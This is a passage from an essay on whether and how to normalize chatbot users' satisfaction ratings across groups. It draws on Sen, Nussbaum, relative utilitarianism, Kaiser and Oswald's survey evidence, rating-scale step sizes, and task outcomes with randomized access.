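According to Nussbaum, who takes the example from Sen, a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, found that 45.6% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Yet widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen attributes the widows' answers to a quiet acceptance of deprivation. Nussbaum adds that the widowers may have been unusually discontented because they had lost the wives who used to look after them.

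If the researchers had also used anchoring vignettes, and the widows had rated the invented patients as healthier than the widowers did, the correction would have lowered the widows' ratings of their own health. But the widows may have accepted bad health only for themselves and judged other people's health much as the widowers did, in which case the vignettes would have changed nothing. This seems at least as likely, because people can think hardship is their own lot without thinking it is everyone's.

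Real contentment belongs in the score if a developer wants to report how pleased users are. But to decide whose answers to improve, the developer also needs to know how much each group would gain from better answers, which a corrected score of 4 or 7 doesn't measure. Rural users with a satisfaction of 7 might gain a great deal from an answer that gets them to a hospital in time, while city users with the same satisfaction might gain almost nothing.

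### Equal voice

When users disagree about how a chatbot should behave, a developer might normalize their ratings to give each of them an equal say. This reason for normalizing is unrelated to accuracy.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, provide a formal basis for this idea. They put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and then add them up:

normalized utility = (utility − utility of worst option) ÷ (utility of best option − utility of worst option)

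These utilities come from choices between gambles, so they don't depend on a rating scale. If someone is indifferent between a middling answer and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best answer and a 40% chance of the worst, the middling answer has a normalized utility of 0.6.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a few reasonable-looking conditions at once. One condition is that society's choice between two options must depend only on how people rank those two, not on how strongly they prefer one to the other. Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting strength of preference count, and showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the new set.

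Suppose Nadia relies on a chatbot for medical advice, and her satisfaction would be 9 with version A and 1 with version B. Tom uses it for film trivia, and his satisfaction would be 5 with A and 6 with B. If these are the only options, a correction that gives 1 to each person's preferred version and 0 to the other produces a tie. This is badly wrong as a measure of total satisfaction, because Nadia is 8 points better off with A and Tom is only 1 point better off with B.

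Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same spread is easier to defend as a way of sharing control than as a way of measuring welfare. Elections also give each person one vote, however much they care. Nobody gains influence by using more of the scale, and the developer doesn't have to work out whether a wide spread reflects strong feelings or a habit. People could still exaggerate by moving middling options toward the ends of the scale.

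Equal voice also addresses part of Sen's complaint. If hardship has weakened all of someone's desires, normalization restores their weight. But it can't bring back a desire the person has given up, so a user who no longer hopes for a diagnosis will not vote for one.

Z-scores apply a similar idea to ratings, but they divide by the spread of a person's scores instead of the distance between the best and worst options. A developer choosing one default personality for all users could reasonably use z-scores to give each user roughly equal influence. The developer should describe this as a decision about fairness, because the scores do not show how much each user would gain.

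Like other kinds of normalization, equal voice can't show which users get bad service. Including the same excellent answer in every user's options would help, but users who get only poor answers would need to know what that answer is like.

### Do satisfaction ratings predict behavior?

People's later choices provide evidence that doesn't depend on how they use a scale. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted moving, separating, changing jobs or going to the hospital the next. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people for 20 to 34 years in Britain, Germany and Australia.

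In all three countries, people who reported less satisfaction were more likely to leave or go to the hospital. The pattern held when Kaiser and Oswald compared each person's scores with their own average and adjusted for changes in income, family and other circumstances, so it cannot be due only to fixed differences between people who give high scores and people who give low ones.

They also compared the satisfaction score with a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and marital status. The single score predicted behavior better than the whole set in 9 of 12 comparisons, though often by a small margin. For example, the model with the satisfaction score explained 9.1% of the variation in German house moves, compared with 8.9% for the model with the other facts.

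These results are strong evidence that changes in a person's rating carry information about how that person feels. They don't show that two groups use the scale in the same way. Comparing people with their own averages removes any fixed amount a person adds to or subtracts from every answer, so the pattern would look the same if every Australian added a point to every answer. Australians reported more satisfaction than Germans with their jobs, homes and partners, and we can't tell from the study how much of that difference is real.

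A developer might try to compare groups by measuring how often people who give a chatbot the same rating stop using it. Suppose 30% of city users who give it a 4 leave within a month, compared with 10% of rural users who give it a 4. Rural users might be more satisfied at a score of 4, or they might have no alternative. Rosa could be very dissatisfied and still keep asking the chatbot about her health. Similarly, Kaiser and Oswald avoided comparing the strength of their predictions across countries because divorce laws, housing markets and job markets also differ.

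They also caution that nobody knows whether the pattern holds in poorer countries. Kaiser suggests in Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour* that researchers next examine whether the link between satisfaction and action differs between men and women or age groups. Such a study would help, but it would also have to measure each group's alternatives.

### Are the steps on a rating scale equal?

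Adding up gains and losses requires knowing the size of each step on the rating scale, as well as who is more satisfied. If a new version moves one user from 4 to 5 and another from 9 to 8, the two changes cancel only if the steps are the same size. In Kaiser and Oswald's data, the chance of leaving fell almost linearly as reported satisfaction rose. Equal steps would explain this if each unit of real satisfaction reduced the chance of leaving by the same amount. Uneven steps could also produce this pattern if the effect of real satisfaction on leaving were uneven in a way that offset them.

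Kaiser and Lepinteur tested the size of the steps more directly on 1,268 people in Britain. They asked half to treat the life satisfaction scale as having equal steps, and compared their answers with the other half's. They also compared people's ratings of their own height and weight with the actual figures, and had some people adjust sliders to show how large each step felt.

They summarized each result with an index:

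unevenness = standard deviation of the step sizes ÷ largest possible standard deviation

The index is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole range. It was 0.105 for the instruction to use equal steps, 0.111 for height, 0.151 for weight and 0.105 for the sliders. Of the people who used the sliders, 42% indicated that their steps were equal.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures mild, which is fair compared with the extreme case. But on a scale from 0 to 10 with an average step of 1, five steps of 0.55 and five of 1.45 would give an index of 0.15, and the larger steps would be more than twice the size of the smaller ones. This helps explain why they found that the direction of an effect was usually reliable but its relative size was not.

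The tests also differed on where the steps were uneven. Results from the instruction to use equal steps suggested that the lowest part of the scale covered a wider range of satisfaction, while the height ratings suggested wider steps near the top. So a developer can't use one curve from this research to correct everyone's scores.

Equal steps alone would not make different people's ratings comparable, because one group's steps could all be twice as large as another's. This is the problem that the term "stretchers" describes. In an earlier version of their study, Kaiser and Lepinteur explicitly assume that all respondents use the scale identically. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organization that studies well-being, treats equal steps and comparability between people as separate requirements. Its pilot survey of 128 people in Britain found tentative support for roughly equal steps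 but was too small to give clear estimates of comparability.

### Task outcomes and randomized access

For some uses of AI, a developer can check whether the answer worked, such as whether a program runs or whether a user with a dangerous symptom reaches a doctor in time. These outcomes matter most to someone who accepts Sen's view, because they show what people managed to do with an answer. They are also relevant to whether people got what they wanted and how much they later suffered.

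Following each user over time removes the effect of fixed rating habits, but people may have different things in mind each time they answer. In Fabian's example, someone thinks about their business when a survey arrives at the end of the financial year and about their family when it arrives near Christmas. A user might likewise judge a chatbot on its help with taxes in April and with recipes in December. Asking about the same task each time would reduce this problem, though the user's standards could still rise as the chatbot improved.

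Randomized access is better for finding out whether a service helps. A developer could give a random half of rural users a version that provides better medical answers. The two halves would start out alike on average, but the better service might change how people use the rating scale later. Tongans who won a visa lottery, for example, earned more than those who lost but placed themselves no higher on a ladder from poor to rich. Fabian points out that they would surely have said yes if asked whether they were on a higher step than before.

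Suppose that, with the better medical answers, 60% of rural users with dangerous symptoms reach a doctor in time instead of 40%, while average satisfaction stays at 7. Sen would count this as a gain in welfare. A hedonist would also expect a gain, because earlier treatment should prevent pain, even if a survey taken right after the conversation would be too early to detect it. If the users really felt no more satisfied, no correction to their ratings could reveal the gain.

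The developer still has to choose which outcomes to measure, and choosing them without asking users could repeat the paternalism that Nussbaum's critics object to. Outcomes also leave out much of what people value. Someone who talks to a chatbot because they are lonely may have no task to complete, and the best evidence of whether the chatbot helps may be what they say about how they feel.
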